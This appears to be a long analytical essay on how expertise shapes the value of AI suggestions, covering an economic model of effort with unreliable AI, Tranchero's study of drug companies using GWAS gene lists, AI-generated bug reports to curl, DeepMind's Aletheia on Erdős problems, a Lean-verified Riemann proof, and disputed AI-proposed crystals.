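*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) includes learning but begins with a simpler problem. A worker and an AI contribute to the same piece of work, and output depends on the worker's effort plus what skill and AI together supply. If the AI is perfectly reliable, output never falls, because the worker reduces his effort by no more than the AI replaces. If the AI sometimes fails and the worker has to choose his effort in advance, output can fall.

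Suppose a job is complete when total input reaches 1, and a partly finished job is worth the fraction completed. The worker's skill supplies 0.2, the AI supplies 0.8 when it works and nothing when it fails, and each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4. If the AI works half the time, relying on it gives him an average payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Supplying the missing 0.8 himself gives him 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so he does the work and the job always gets finished. If the AI works 70% of the time, relying on it gives him 0.76, so he stops working and average output falls from 1 to 0.76.

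A more capable tool can also lower average output, even if its reliability stays at 70%. With no AI, output is 1. If the AI supplies 0.4 when it works, the worker supplies the other 0.6 and average output is 0.88. If the AI supplies 0.8 when it works, the worker supplies only 0.2 and average output is 0.76.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly extra input loses its value. If output is *p*(*x*) for total input *x*, this is measured by −*p*″(*x*)/*p*′(*x*), which economists call absolute risk aversion. Aouad and colleagues prove that if this measure rises with *x*, a more capable but unreliable tool at first lowers output, which may recover later. If it falls with *x*, as when output grows with the logarithm of input, a more capable tool always raises output. The paradox therefore occurs mainly in tasks with something like a ceiling, where extra input adds nothing once the job is finished.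 It also disappears if the worker can inspect the AI's output perfectly before deciding how hard to work.

### How a workforce could split

Aouad and colleagues next tie that last condition to expertise by assuming that more skilled workers are better at telling whether the AI has failed. They also assume that effort builds skill and that skill decays.

In a variant of the same job, the AI works 70% of the time and now supplies all the input when it does. Workers have a skill level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Those at 0.2 can't tell good output from bad. They make no effort, because it costs 0.4 per unit and they expect to need it only 30% of the time. Workers at 0.5 and 0.8 spot every failure and step in when it happens, so their effort averages 0.15 at skill 0.5 and 0.06 at skill 0.8.

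Suppose that workers who make no effort move up a level half as fast as skill decays, and that workers who make an effort of 0.15 move up twice as fast as it decays. In the long run, the middle group will be half the size of the bottom group and the top group will be twice the size of the middle group, so 40% of workers will be low-skilled, 20% middle-skilled and 40% high-skilled. Without AI, the least skilled would have to work hardest, and more than half of workers would reach the top level.

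Aouad and colleagues call this split *skill polarisation*. It depends on unequal ability to verify, because the long-run skill distribution in their model has a single peak if everyone checks equally well. Their theorem shows only that, under certain conditions, some combination of skill levels and decay rate produces a split, so it is no reason to expect one in every office. Experiments discussed later measure whether AI use erodes skill.

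### Narrowing first, widening later

Inequality can also change because the tool improves. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until he runs out of ideas. They separate *implementation skill* (how well he carries out an improvement) from *opportunity judgment* (how often he spots one).

In their main example, a tool raises the value of each improvement more for people with weak implementation skill. If an improvement is worth 1 from a strong implementer and 0.5 from a weak one, and the tool raises these values to 1.25 and 1, the gap per improvement halves. But if two strong implementers spot three and five opportunities, the tool raises their totals from 3 and 5 to 3.75 and 6.25, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.5.

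When workers differ in both implementation skill and opportunity judgment, wage variance can first fall and then rise as the tool improves, provided the differences in implementation skill are large enough relative to those in judgment. If workers differ only in how often they spot opportunities, better tools widen the wage gap from the start. The result also depends on how inequality is measured, because wages can become more equal relative to the average while the absolute gaps grow.

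Agrawal and colleagues suggest that workplace studies in which AI narrows gaps may cover only the first phase. That may be right, but in their model the gaps later widen because some people see more things worth doing. Catching false positives plays no part, so the widening doesn't support the idea that experts gain because they screen better.

### What data could refute

The delegation model's predictions are the easiest to test. An employer could plant known errors in AI output, record how long each worker spends checking, and measure how many errors each can catch when told to try. Where stakes and workload are similar, the worst checkers should check the least, and most people should delegate either almost none of their work or almost all of it. If poor checkers put in as much effort as good ones and still miss the errors, the cause is more likely to be misjudgment than a rational decision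 to save effort. Raising the penalty for errors should also make people check more or delegate less, and if it does neither, incentives are not the problem.

A sharper test would track workers' results after an upgrade to a tool that is still less accurate than they are. Among poor checkers, results should get worse for those who had been working by hand and start to delegate, and better for those who were already delegating. Improvement in both groups would count against the model.

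Skill polarisation is harder to refute, because a workforce that doesn't split may have a decay rate at which the theory predicts no split. The difference in effort that drives polarisation is easier to test. With AI, more skilled workers should sometimes put in more effort than less skilled ones, and the extra effort should come mostly on tasks where the AI has failed.

The U-shaped curve is the hardest to test, because a study that finds either narrowing or widening fits one side of it. Researchers would have to follow similar workers through several generations of a tool and measure implementation skill and opportunity judgment separately. If better tools kept shrinking the gap between people who spot many opportunities and those who spot few, the explanation for the later widening would be wrong.

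## Observation: drug companies and genetic predictions

Before a company can develop a drug, it has to choose a target, usually a gene or the protein the gene encodes. Drug development takes 10 to 15 years and costs $2.6 billion on average, and a company may not learn that it chose the wrong target until a clinical trial fails.

Since 2005, geneticists have published lists of genes that may play a part in particular diseases. Any company can read these lists, but most of the entries turn out to be wrong. Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, asked which companies pursued the wrong entries, and whether companies that had already studied a gene chose better. His paper is the closest credible test of the mechanism that the withdrawn materials preprint described. In August 2026, Tranchero listed it as a working paper in its first round of revisions for a journal. The estimates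 below come from the October 2023 draft and may have changed since.

### How a list of genes becomes a set of predictions

A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) compares the DNA of people with and without a disease. Researchers check up to millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single chemical letter, looking for variants that are more common among the patients.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 patients carry a certain variant, compared with 20% of 1,000 healthy people. If the variant had nothing to do with the disease, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in four million comparisons. Because one study may make a million comparisons, geneticists often require a result that chance would produce less than once in 20 million, and this gap would not meet that threshold.

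The researchers don't start with a theory about any particular gene, and the result doesn't explain how a gene affects the disease. In 2006, for example, Duerr and colleagues compared 567 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 571 healthy people, and linked the disease to IL23R, then one of the least studied human genes. Later work showed that the gene encodes a receptor that helps trigger inflammation. Companies then adapted existing psoriasis drugs that act on the same pathway, such as ustekinumab, to treat Crohn's disease.

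In 2006, a company could have read that IL23R was a possible target without knowing anything about the gene's function. In this respect, a GWAS association is a suggestion like one from an AI tool.

### Sorting true associations from false ones

Tranchero collected 17,965 gene-disease associations that 1,259 GWASs reported for the first time between 2005 and 2019. The average study reported 14 new associations, of which 12 were false positives by his measure. A few very long lists pull up the average, and the median study reported only four.

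Usually, nobody learns whether a suggestion was good unless someone pays to test it. GWASs are an exception because each new one scans the whole genome again, including genes that no company has worked on. Tranchero counted an association as true only if a later GWAS of the same disease found it again. By this measure, the lists had a precision of 15.7%.

That figure probably makes the lists look worse than they were. The first study to detect a real but weak effect often overestimates it by chance, which geneticists call the winner's curse, so a later study may miss it. Columbia University's *Genome-wide association studies, minus the Winner's Curse, are shown to be reliable* describes an analysis that corrected for this in 332 GWAS papers. Tranchero's rule would also count an association as false if it first appeared in the latest study of a disease, only because nobody had checked it yet.

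Hermosilla and Lemus (2019), in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science*, call GWAS results credible because researchers apply the one-in-20-million threshold and repeat the finding in a second sample. But Tranchero says the GWAS Catalog, the public database he used, has a much looser threshold and accepts results that chance would produce once in 100,000 comparisons. With a million independent comparisons, about ten variants would pass by chance. He also counted only associations with protein-coding genes, and researchers often attribute a real signal to the wrong gene. He cites other work in which about 40% of associations held up once the stretches between genes were included.

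If these errors affect all companies equally, they make the measured difference between good and bad selection smaller than the real one. "True" here means only that the genetic link is real, and a real link can still be useless for treatment.

### Tracing what companies pursued and what they knew

Drug companies don't publish lists of the targets they are considering, so Tranchero used patent applications as a sign of early investment. Software extracted the names of genes and diseases from the full text of 148,232 US applications, and a manual check found that at least 95% were correct. The extracted names show which of a study's 14 associations a company pursued, whereas a citation of the study would not.

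Patent applications are a rough measure of spending. The median application covers 13 gene-disease pairs and the average covers 188, so a company may not have done much work on any one pair. An application also costs far less than a trial.

Tranchero treated a company as knowing a gene if its scientists had published research on it before the GWAS appeared, even if that research concerned another disease. We call such a company *experienced* with that gene and any other company a *newcomer* to it. A large company may therefore be experienced with one gene and a newcomer to another.

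His regressions compare the change in patenting on a gene-disease pair after a GWAS first links the two with the change for pairs that no GWAS has linked yet. They also allow for changes in the general popularity of each gene and each disease. Academic teams produce most GWASs and publish the results, so all companies see the same list. Because the scan covers the whole genome, the researchers can't favour genes that companies already find promising. Patenting on the reported pairs followed no unusual trend before publication, which makes it more plausible that the lists caused the later change in patenting.

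### How companies reacted

Across all pairs, companies filed an average of 0.13 patent applications per pair per year. After a GWAS reported a pair, the number rose by 0.16, or 125% of that average. But the average includes millions of pairs that nobody has ever worked on. The reported pairs probably had more applications to begin with, so the percentage increase for them may have been smaller.

Companies filed only 0.07 extra applications a year for each association that later failed, compared with 0.55 for each one that researchers later confirmed. But there were so many failures that they accounted for 34.8% of the total increase. If companies had chosen at random from the lists, 84% of their extra applications would have gone to false positives, so as a group they did much better than chance.

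Some of that success came from later research rather than judgment. Companies kept filing patents for years after a GWAS appeared, so they could stop working on an association once new findings contradicted it. Patenting on false positives did rise at first and then fall.

Newcomers reacted more strongly than experienced companies. Relative to each group's usual rate, patenting on reported pairs rose by 134% among newcomers and 101% among experienced companies. Tranchero expected this from his model of the choice. The model resembles the ranked list described earlier, except that a company learns what a project is worth only after paying for it.

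In his example, each project costs 40 and a list contains seven projects worth 55 on average. An experienced company ranks them well and picks projects worth 100, 80 and 90. It knows that the remaining four are worth less than 29 on average, so it stops with a profit of 150. A newcomer picks projects worth 100, 30 and 90. The remaining four are worth about 41 on average, so it buys a fourth project, worth 50, and ends with a profit of 110. It invests more and earns less because it missed a good project early on.

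But the stronger reaction may have another explanation. A company that has worked on a gene for years may already have filed most of the patents it wants, so it would react less even if it were no better at judging the lists.

### Did experienced companies choose better?

Tranchero found a statistically significant rise in patenting on false positives only among newcomers. This doesn't show that the two groups differ, because the estimate for experienced companies is also positive, and it is imprecise. False positives account for 31% of the extra applications from experienced companies and 36% of those from newcomers, by the same calculation that gives 34.8% for all companies.

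Another way to compare the groups is to divide each group's extra patenting per confirmed association by its extra patenting per failed one. In the screening example, the expert was eight times as likely to test a good compound as a bad one, and the novice only 1.2 times. The table gives similar ratios based on Tranchero's estimates, with patent applications expressed per 100 associations per year.

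| Associations included | Companies | Extra applications, later failed | Extra applications, later confirmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Experienced | 1.4 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| All | Newcomers | 5.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 |
| Little-studied genes | Experienced | 0.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Little-studied genes | Newcomers | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lists of up to 55 associations | Experienced | 1.9 | 17.3 | 8.9 |
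| Lists of up to 55 associations | Newcomers | 4.8 | 53.2 | 11.2 |

Across all associations, newcomers resemble the expert in the example much more than the novice. The ratios for both groups are inflated because they include patents that companies filed after later studies had confirmed an association. The difference between 9.8 and 7.7 is well within the margin of error.

The groups differ much more for genes that scientists had rarely studied before 2005. Newcomers filed only slightly more patent applications on the true associations than on the false ones, and chance could explain even that. This makes sense, because anyone can read up on a famous gene, but there may be little to read about an obscure one, so a company's own research becomes more valuable. Still, experienced companies filed few applications on such genes, so their ratio is uncertain.

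The experienced companies' advantage disappears without the studies that have more than 55 associations, which account for about half of all associations. Newcomers may therefore have made mistakes mainly with very long lists. If AI tools produce longer lists than most geneticists do, this problem would matter more for AI predictions than for the typical GWAS.

The best evidence that experienced companies choose better comes from cases where researchers named the wrong gene, and it doesn't depend on later studies confirming anything. A GWAS detects a location in the DNA associated with a disease, and the researchers then decide which gene it affects. Particularly in the early years, they sometimes named a neighbouring gene by mistake, and the curators of the GWAS Catalog later corrected them. Tranchero found 9,273 such cases. Newcomers filed 0.145 more applications a year on each pair of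 a disease and a wrongly named gene, about one and a half times their usual rate. Experienced companies filed slightly fewer than before, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The margins of error for the two groups don't overlap, even relative to their usual rates. Presumably, someone who knows what the named gene does can see that it is an unlikely cause of the disease.

### Bad targets pursued and good ones missed

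A company that distrusts every list can easily avoid bad targets, but it will also miss the good ones. To check whether experienced companies were merely cautious, Tranchero used scores from Open Targets, a public-private partnership that rates the evidence linking each gene to each disease.

For pairs in the lowest-scoring tenth, newcomers increased their patenting by 47% after a GWAS, while experienced companies increased theirs by a statistically insignificant 10%. In the highest-scoring tenth, newcomers increased theirs by 22% and experienced companies by 25%, so experienced companies weren't just cautious. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from newcomers pursuing low-scoring targets, with little sign that newcomers overlooked the best ones. The scores partly reflect how much research a pair has attracted, so a neglected target may score low without being bad.

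Tranchero's results on new drugs are less clear. He found that experienced companies brought significantly more new molecules into early development for confirmed associations, and concluded that newcomers missed these opportunities. But the estimated increase for newcomers is larger in absolute terms, though too imprecise to be statistically significant. He advises caution about this result because companies often license promising compounds from one another.

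False positives wasted effort. Patents on confirmed associations attracted more citations and had a higher estimated market value, but patenting on failed ones brought no detectable gain in either. Tranchero also found no benefits for work on the same gene in similar diseases, where lessons from the mistakes might have been useful.

Tranchero did not observe costs or profits, so he can't show whether newcomers would have been better off without the lists. Newcomers also patented many of the associations that turned out to be true. In his numerical example, both companies gain from the list because neither would have invested without it, but the experienced one gains more. His results are therefore evidence of complementarity at most, and they don't establish the harsh version, in which novices end up worse off.

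Experience with a gene also doesn't protect a company from an expensive failure. GlaxoSmithKline was already working on PLA2G7 as a target for preventing heart attacks when a 2010 GWAS reported the link. Other companies then rushed to patent the same gene-disease pair. In 2014, GlaxoSmithKline announced that darapladib, its drug for this target, had failed in two clinical trials. GlaxoSmithKline had the most experience with the target, and it paid for the trials that led the other companies to drop it.

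### What kind of knowledge helped

Experienced companies might simply be larger, better run or better connected. Tranchero split the companies by size and found that newcomers reacted more strongly among both small and large companies. He also removed every GWAS with an industry co-author or industry funding, in case companies had learned from their own scientists which associations to trust. The ratios barely changed, at 9.6 for experienced companies and 7.0 for newcomers.

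He then compared how each company treated genes it had studied with how it treated genes it hadn't. A company that works on Alzheimer's disease, for example, may have studied two of the ten genes on a new list. When companies knew the gene, they filed fewer applications on false associations and more on true ones. General competence can't explain this difference. Only the direction of the result is usable, because the estimated drop for false associations, 0.13 applications, is more than 20 times the average number that companies filed on them.

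Companies also choose which genes to study, and may choose genes for which they already have promising leads. Tranchero therefore describes the comparisons within companies as suggestive correlations, not as proof that knowledge caused the better choices.

Tranchero sorted companies' earlier publications by type to find out what kind of knowledge mattered. Only *translational* research on the gene, which applies basic biology to a disease without being a clinical trial, was associated with fewer patents on false positives. Clinical research on the gene, experience with the disease, and earlier patents were not. He concludes that companies avoid bad targets by understanding biological mechanisms, not by having done a lot of research or by being able to test targets cheaply.

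Understanding is harder to separate from cheap testing than this suggests. Much translational research uses cells or animals, and a laboratory that already has the right ones can quickly test a new idea about the gene. One of Tranchero's interviewees, at the biotech company Denali Therapeutics, described something closer to intuition, saying that the company's scientists were so immersed in neuroscience that they "kind of know off-the-cuff" whether a target is worth pursuing.

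A company without such knowledge can also wait for other scientists to check the association. Each year a company waited before filing its first patent on a pair lowered the chance that the association was false by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 53%. Later patents received fewer citations, perhaps because competitors had already claimed the best ideas, or because they had had less time to be cited.

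### From genetic lists to AI tools

A GWAS is a large set of simple statistical tests, not a modern AI system. Researchers now add machine learning to such studies, partly to make the predictions more useful. Jiang, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery*, work on a method that combines GWAS data with a knowledge graph, a network of known biological relationships. They aim to get from associations to causes, which is much of what the experienced companies in Tranchero's study had to do for themselves. If such methods succeed, a company's own knowledge of a gene may become less valuable.

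AI can also add false positives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that a common type of machine-learning algorithm can wrongly link genetic variants to type 2 diabetes. This happens when researchers treat a person's predicted risk as their actual risk. Screening such results takes some knowledge of both the gene and how the algorithm works.

In *AI on Drugs*, Wu and Lou (2021) measured companies' AI capability more directly, using patents and job postings. Companies with more AI capability found more new drug-target pairs for preclinical studies. The link was strongest for drugs that act on a disease in a known way and are moderately novel chemically. AI helped less with diseases that had no existing treatment, where companies have the least information.

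The main effect in *AI on Drugs* came from employees who combined AI skills with expertise in drug discovery, not from those with AI skills only. Like Tranchero, Wu and Lou find that domain expertise matters, but they give a different reason. They argue that building and improving an AI tool takes repeated contributions from both AI and drug discovery experts, so domain experts help produce the suggestions as well as screen them. Their result doesn't show what would happen if an outsider received the finished tool.

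Companies may also be able to use AI to judge other people's ideas. Lou and Rawley (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Alliances, and Innovation* that drug companies with greater AI resources developed more drugs through alliances. They propose that AI helps these companies evaluate information from their partners. If they are right, companies use software for some of the judging that Tranchero attributes to domain expertise. An alliance may also give a company access to expertise it lacks. Tranchero suggests that newcomers could pay outside experts to assess predictions, but he didn't study whether they do.

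The biology of a disease may matter as much as the expertise of the company using the genetic predictions. Using data on 26,120 new therapies from 2003 to 2012, Hermosilla and Lemus found that more GWAS knowledge was associated with more new therapies for relatively simple diseases. They found no significant link for diseases that involve many genes or share genes with many other diseases. They did not separate companies by expertise, so their result doesn't contradict Tranchero's. But it suggests that even a company that could identify every true association might struggle to turn those associations into drugs for the most complex diseases.

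Studies of other public maps differ on who gains. Tranchero cites Nagaraj's finding that satellite images increased gold discoveries and encouraged new companies to enter the industry, and Kao's finding that maps of cancer genes favoured established drug companies. He suggests that newcomers benefit when data are easy to interpret, and experts when they are not. This fits his own finding that newcomers struggled most with obscure genes, but gold mining and cancer research differ in many other ways, including how long it takes to discover a mistake.

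## Observation: AI-written bug reports, proofs and proposed materials

A drug company that picks a bad target loses its own money. With many AI tools, however, one person generates the suggestions and someone else has to check them. This has happened with bug reports, mathematical proofs and proposed crystals, and in each case the candidates far outnumbered the people able to judge them.

### Bug reports to curl

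curl is a free program that moves data over the internet. It is built into phones, cars and televisions, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anyone could send a report, and a small security team had to read every one.

By January 2024 the curl project had received 415 reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, counted 64 real vulnerabilities and 77 ordinary bugs among them. The other two thirds were neither, but they had rarely wasted much of his time because most were obviously bad.

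Chatbots made bad bug reports look credible. On 28 December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The report was detailed and in proper English, and it included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the reported flaw. He then questioned the reporter, got more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

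In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that 20% of the year's submissions to curl were "AI slop" and that only 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI was behind many of the other bad reports too. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The team therefore spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed, compared with the 10 to 80 it would have spent when 15% of reports were genuine. Some of its seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

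False positives placed a heavy burden on the experts here, while the people who sent the bad reports lost almost nothing. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered a user's reputation for an invalid one, but the user could open a new account. Like the novice whose tests somebody else paid for, the senders had little reason to stop.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project also moved its reports to GitHub, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards.

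Proposed changes to curl's code never caused the same trouble, although AI can write those too. About 200 automatic checks run on each change, and the maintainers don't have to look at it until it passes, whereas they had no similarly easy way to test a claim about a vulnerability.

### What skilled researchers found in the same code

In September 2025, while the bad reports were still arriving, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of more than 200 possible problems. He had found most of them with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. Stenberg (2025) reported in *A new breed of analyzers* that the list led to about 50 fixes. Some of the rest were false positives, but many were real issues too minor to bother with, or matters on which the maintainers disagreed. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the company Aisle brought the total above 400.

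One flaw had been in curl's code for over a decade. If another computer sent a security message of the wrong length, curl did not release some memory, so repeated messages could make it use more and more. Tests would have caught the leak only if they ran that exact case.

*AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen, credited the result to a researcher, Rogers, who used the tools the right way. That fits the claim that expertise makes AI suggestions valuable, but Rogers also had better tools than somebody pasting code into a chatbot. He explains in *Retrospective* that he had tried most of the AI scanners on the market, both on code with known vulnerabilities and on open-source projects. His expertise may have mattered most in choosing the scanner, and it is unclear how a beginner with the same one would have done.

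Both good and bad AI reports kept arriving for months. Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2025 mentions six new reports, two of them clearly slop, and three confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, all found by AI tools.

### Better reports, but more work

Report quality improved abruptly in March 2026. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them now involved AI.

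When a reader asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which may have driven away people who were guessing for money. That alone should have reduced the number of reports, but the number rose, so better tools probably explain most of the difference.

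The table shows how the mix changed, using Stenberg's later figures for ordinary bugs in 2026. The last row is a single batch from the AI company Anthropic, which began scanning curl in the autumn at the project's request.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| First half of 2025 | about 5% | – | – |
| Other reports in 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 40% |
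| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

Anthropic announced 45 vulnerabilities by email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix. The batch's precision was therefore 11% counting only confirmed vulnerabilities, or 91% counting ordinary bugs as well. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for vulnerabilities, which lowers the first figure.

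A scan in May with Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, had produced a similar disagreement. Stenberg's post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the security team accepted one after several hours of review. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The model could analyse the code well enough, but it was poor at judging which defects mattered, which still required people who knew how curl's users behave.

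They couldn't ignore such reports either. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. In rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The project confirmed the vulnerability within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks.

The maintainers were still overloaded after precision improved. By late May, reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024. A good report also takes longer to deal with than a bad one, because somebody has to write the patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was working 50-hour weeks, and his wife had begun to worry about him. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that it could recover. Since 26 October it has handled minor ones in public so that outsiders can help.

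By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had found in almost seven years. curl's users are safer as a result. The extra work fell on the maintainers, as it had with the slop, but now most of the suggestions were useful.

### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. For one week in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems the site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the answers.

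Aletheia first checked its own work, in ordinary mathematical language, and kept 212 candidate solutions. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then reviewed these quickly, accepting some mistakes in order to narrow them to 27. A smaller group of specialists examined the 27 carefully and asked outside experts whether the results were new. The team gave a definite grade to 200 of the 212 candidates.

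| Grade | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 13, five pointed to an already published solution and four rediscovered one. The other four, 2% of the graded candidates, were apparently new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself.

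The 50 empty solutions came from ambiguous or badly worded problem statements, and a reader who checked only the logic would have passed them all. For example, nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it often used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term.

Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether a solution was already in the literature, more than they spent checking the logic, and the number of new results fell from nine to four as they looked. One simple counterexample matched a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. Experts also disagreed about whether one proof was correct. Four of five mathematicians accepted it, while the fifth thought it skipped an important step, and discussion didn't settle the disagreement.

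DeepMind and its academic partners did most of the screening before they published, unlike the people who sent slop to curl. Other mathematicians received 13 results instead of 212, although some gave their time as advisers. The specialists couldn't have read answers to all 700 problems, so nobody knows how many good solutions Aletheia's own check rejected.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which proofs are detailed enough for a small program, called a kernel, to check each step. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, so no mathematician has to search for the gap.

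On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, although some other checks were still running. By comparison, Stenberg says one person needs at least half an hour to look at a single curl report.

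The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it by then. Skill at spotting bad proofs matters little when checking is this easy, because the community could have rejected a thousand wrong ones using only some computing time.

Someone still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. A proof can be flawless but prove something slightly different from what its title says, so two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that version. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that this version was in Mathlib before the proof, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit himself.

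Experts need to vet the statement of a famous problem only once, and can then use it to check every attempted proof. The Erdős problems are harder to vet because there are hundreds of them and many are loosely worded. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the website listed it, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But the team learned from outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. Lean would still have certified a proof of the misstated problem.

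Lean can't show whether a result is new or important either. Anthropic had a Lean version of an earlier Claude result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and it passed the standard check, but two of the company's mathematicians still examined how the work related to earlier research. KIberblick observed that the community certified the Riemann proof before anyone understood it. Experts' work is shifting from finding errors to choosing the statements to prove and making sense of the results.

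In February 2026, Feng and colleagues identified another limit on Lean. Little published mathematics existed in the language, so an AI using it had few results to build on. That limit has eased quickly. In May, according to Lean's website, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously proved nine Erdős problems. On 1 August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean certificates. The Riemann proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so everything else it needed is in those 17 million lines.

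### Crystals that may not be new

No software can check a proposed material as conclusively as a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, published by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind in November 2023, introduced GNoME, a model that proposed crystal structures and predicted their energy. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the promising ones. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. This process produced 2.2 million structures that looked stable against previously known materials, and about 380,000 of them remained stable once the new structures were compared with each other.

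By the end of training, more than 80% of the structures the model picked passed the calculation. That is high precision, but the calculation is an intermediate screen that takes few resources, and it doesn't show that anyone can make the crystal or would want to. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures, and nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

Two experienced materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. They thought the method promising but said it needed to incorporate more knowledge of synthesis and crystallography.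 DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that other scientists had already made in the laboratory.

A second paper, published alongside GNoME's, seemed to show that such crystals could be made. Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning system identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The paper reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and DeepMind's data provided a further check on their stability.

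Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days that the X-ray analysis was poor. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Most of the dispute is about disorder, in which different atoms mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. The software may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. If the atoms mix in the furnace instead, the result is a different and often well-known compound. The ordered and disordered compounds can have very similar X-ray patterns, but the ordered one usually has some weak extra peaks, which a trained crystallographer looks for. Palgrave and his co-authors judged that about two thirds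 of the reported successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, agreed with its critics that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the system had. He maintained that the laboratory had made its target compounds, and that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides did not agree on how many of the compounds were new, and estimates ranged from none to 41.

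The A-Lab's developers paid for the robots and the failed syntheses. Like the curl team, the critics spent their own time on checking, but they reanalyzed the results only after a leading journal had published them. A filter on proposed designs, such as the MIT component mentioned at the start, would not correct a misreading of an X-ray pattern.

### Who is missing from the records

None of these records has a comparison group. Stenberg doesn't know how old or experienced most of curl's reporters are, so he can't compare what experts and novices gained from AI. DeepMind did not ask a similar group of mathematicians to spend the same weeks on Erdős problems without Aletheia. Without it, mathematicians might have solved more than four problems, or spent the time on something more important.

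The cases also became known because they were unusual. In HackerOne's data, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers of reports while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that the money attracted the slop, but those projects paid too, so the 2025 flood may have had more to do with curl than with bounties. The later wave of good reports seems more widespread, since maintainers of Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, among others, told him they saw it too.

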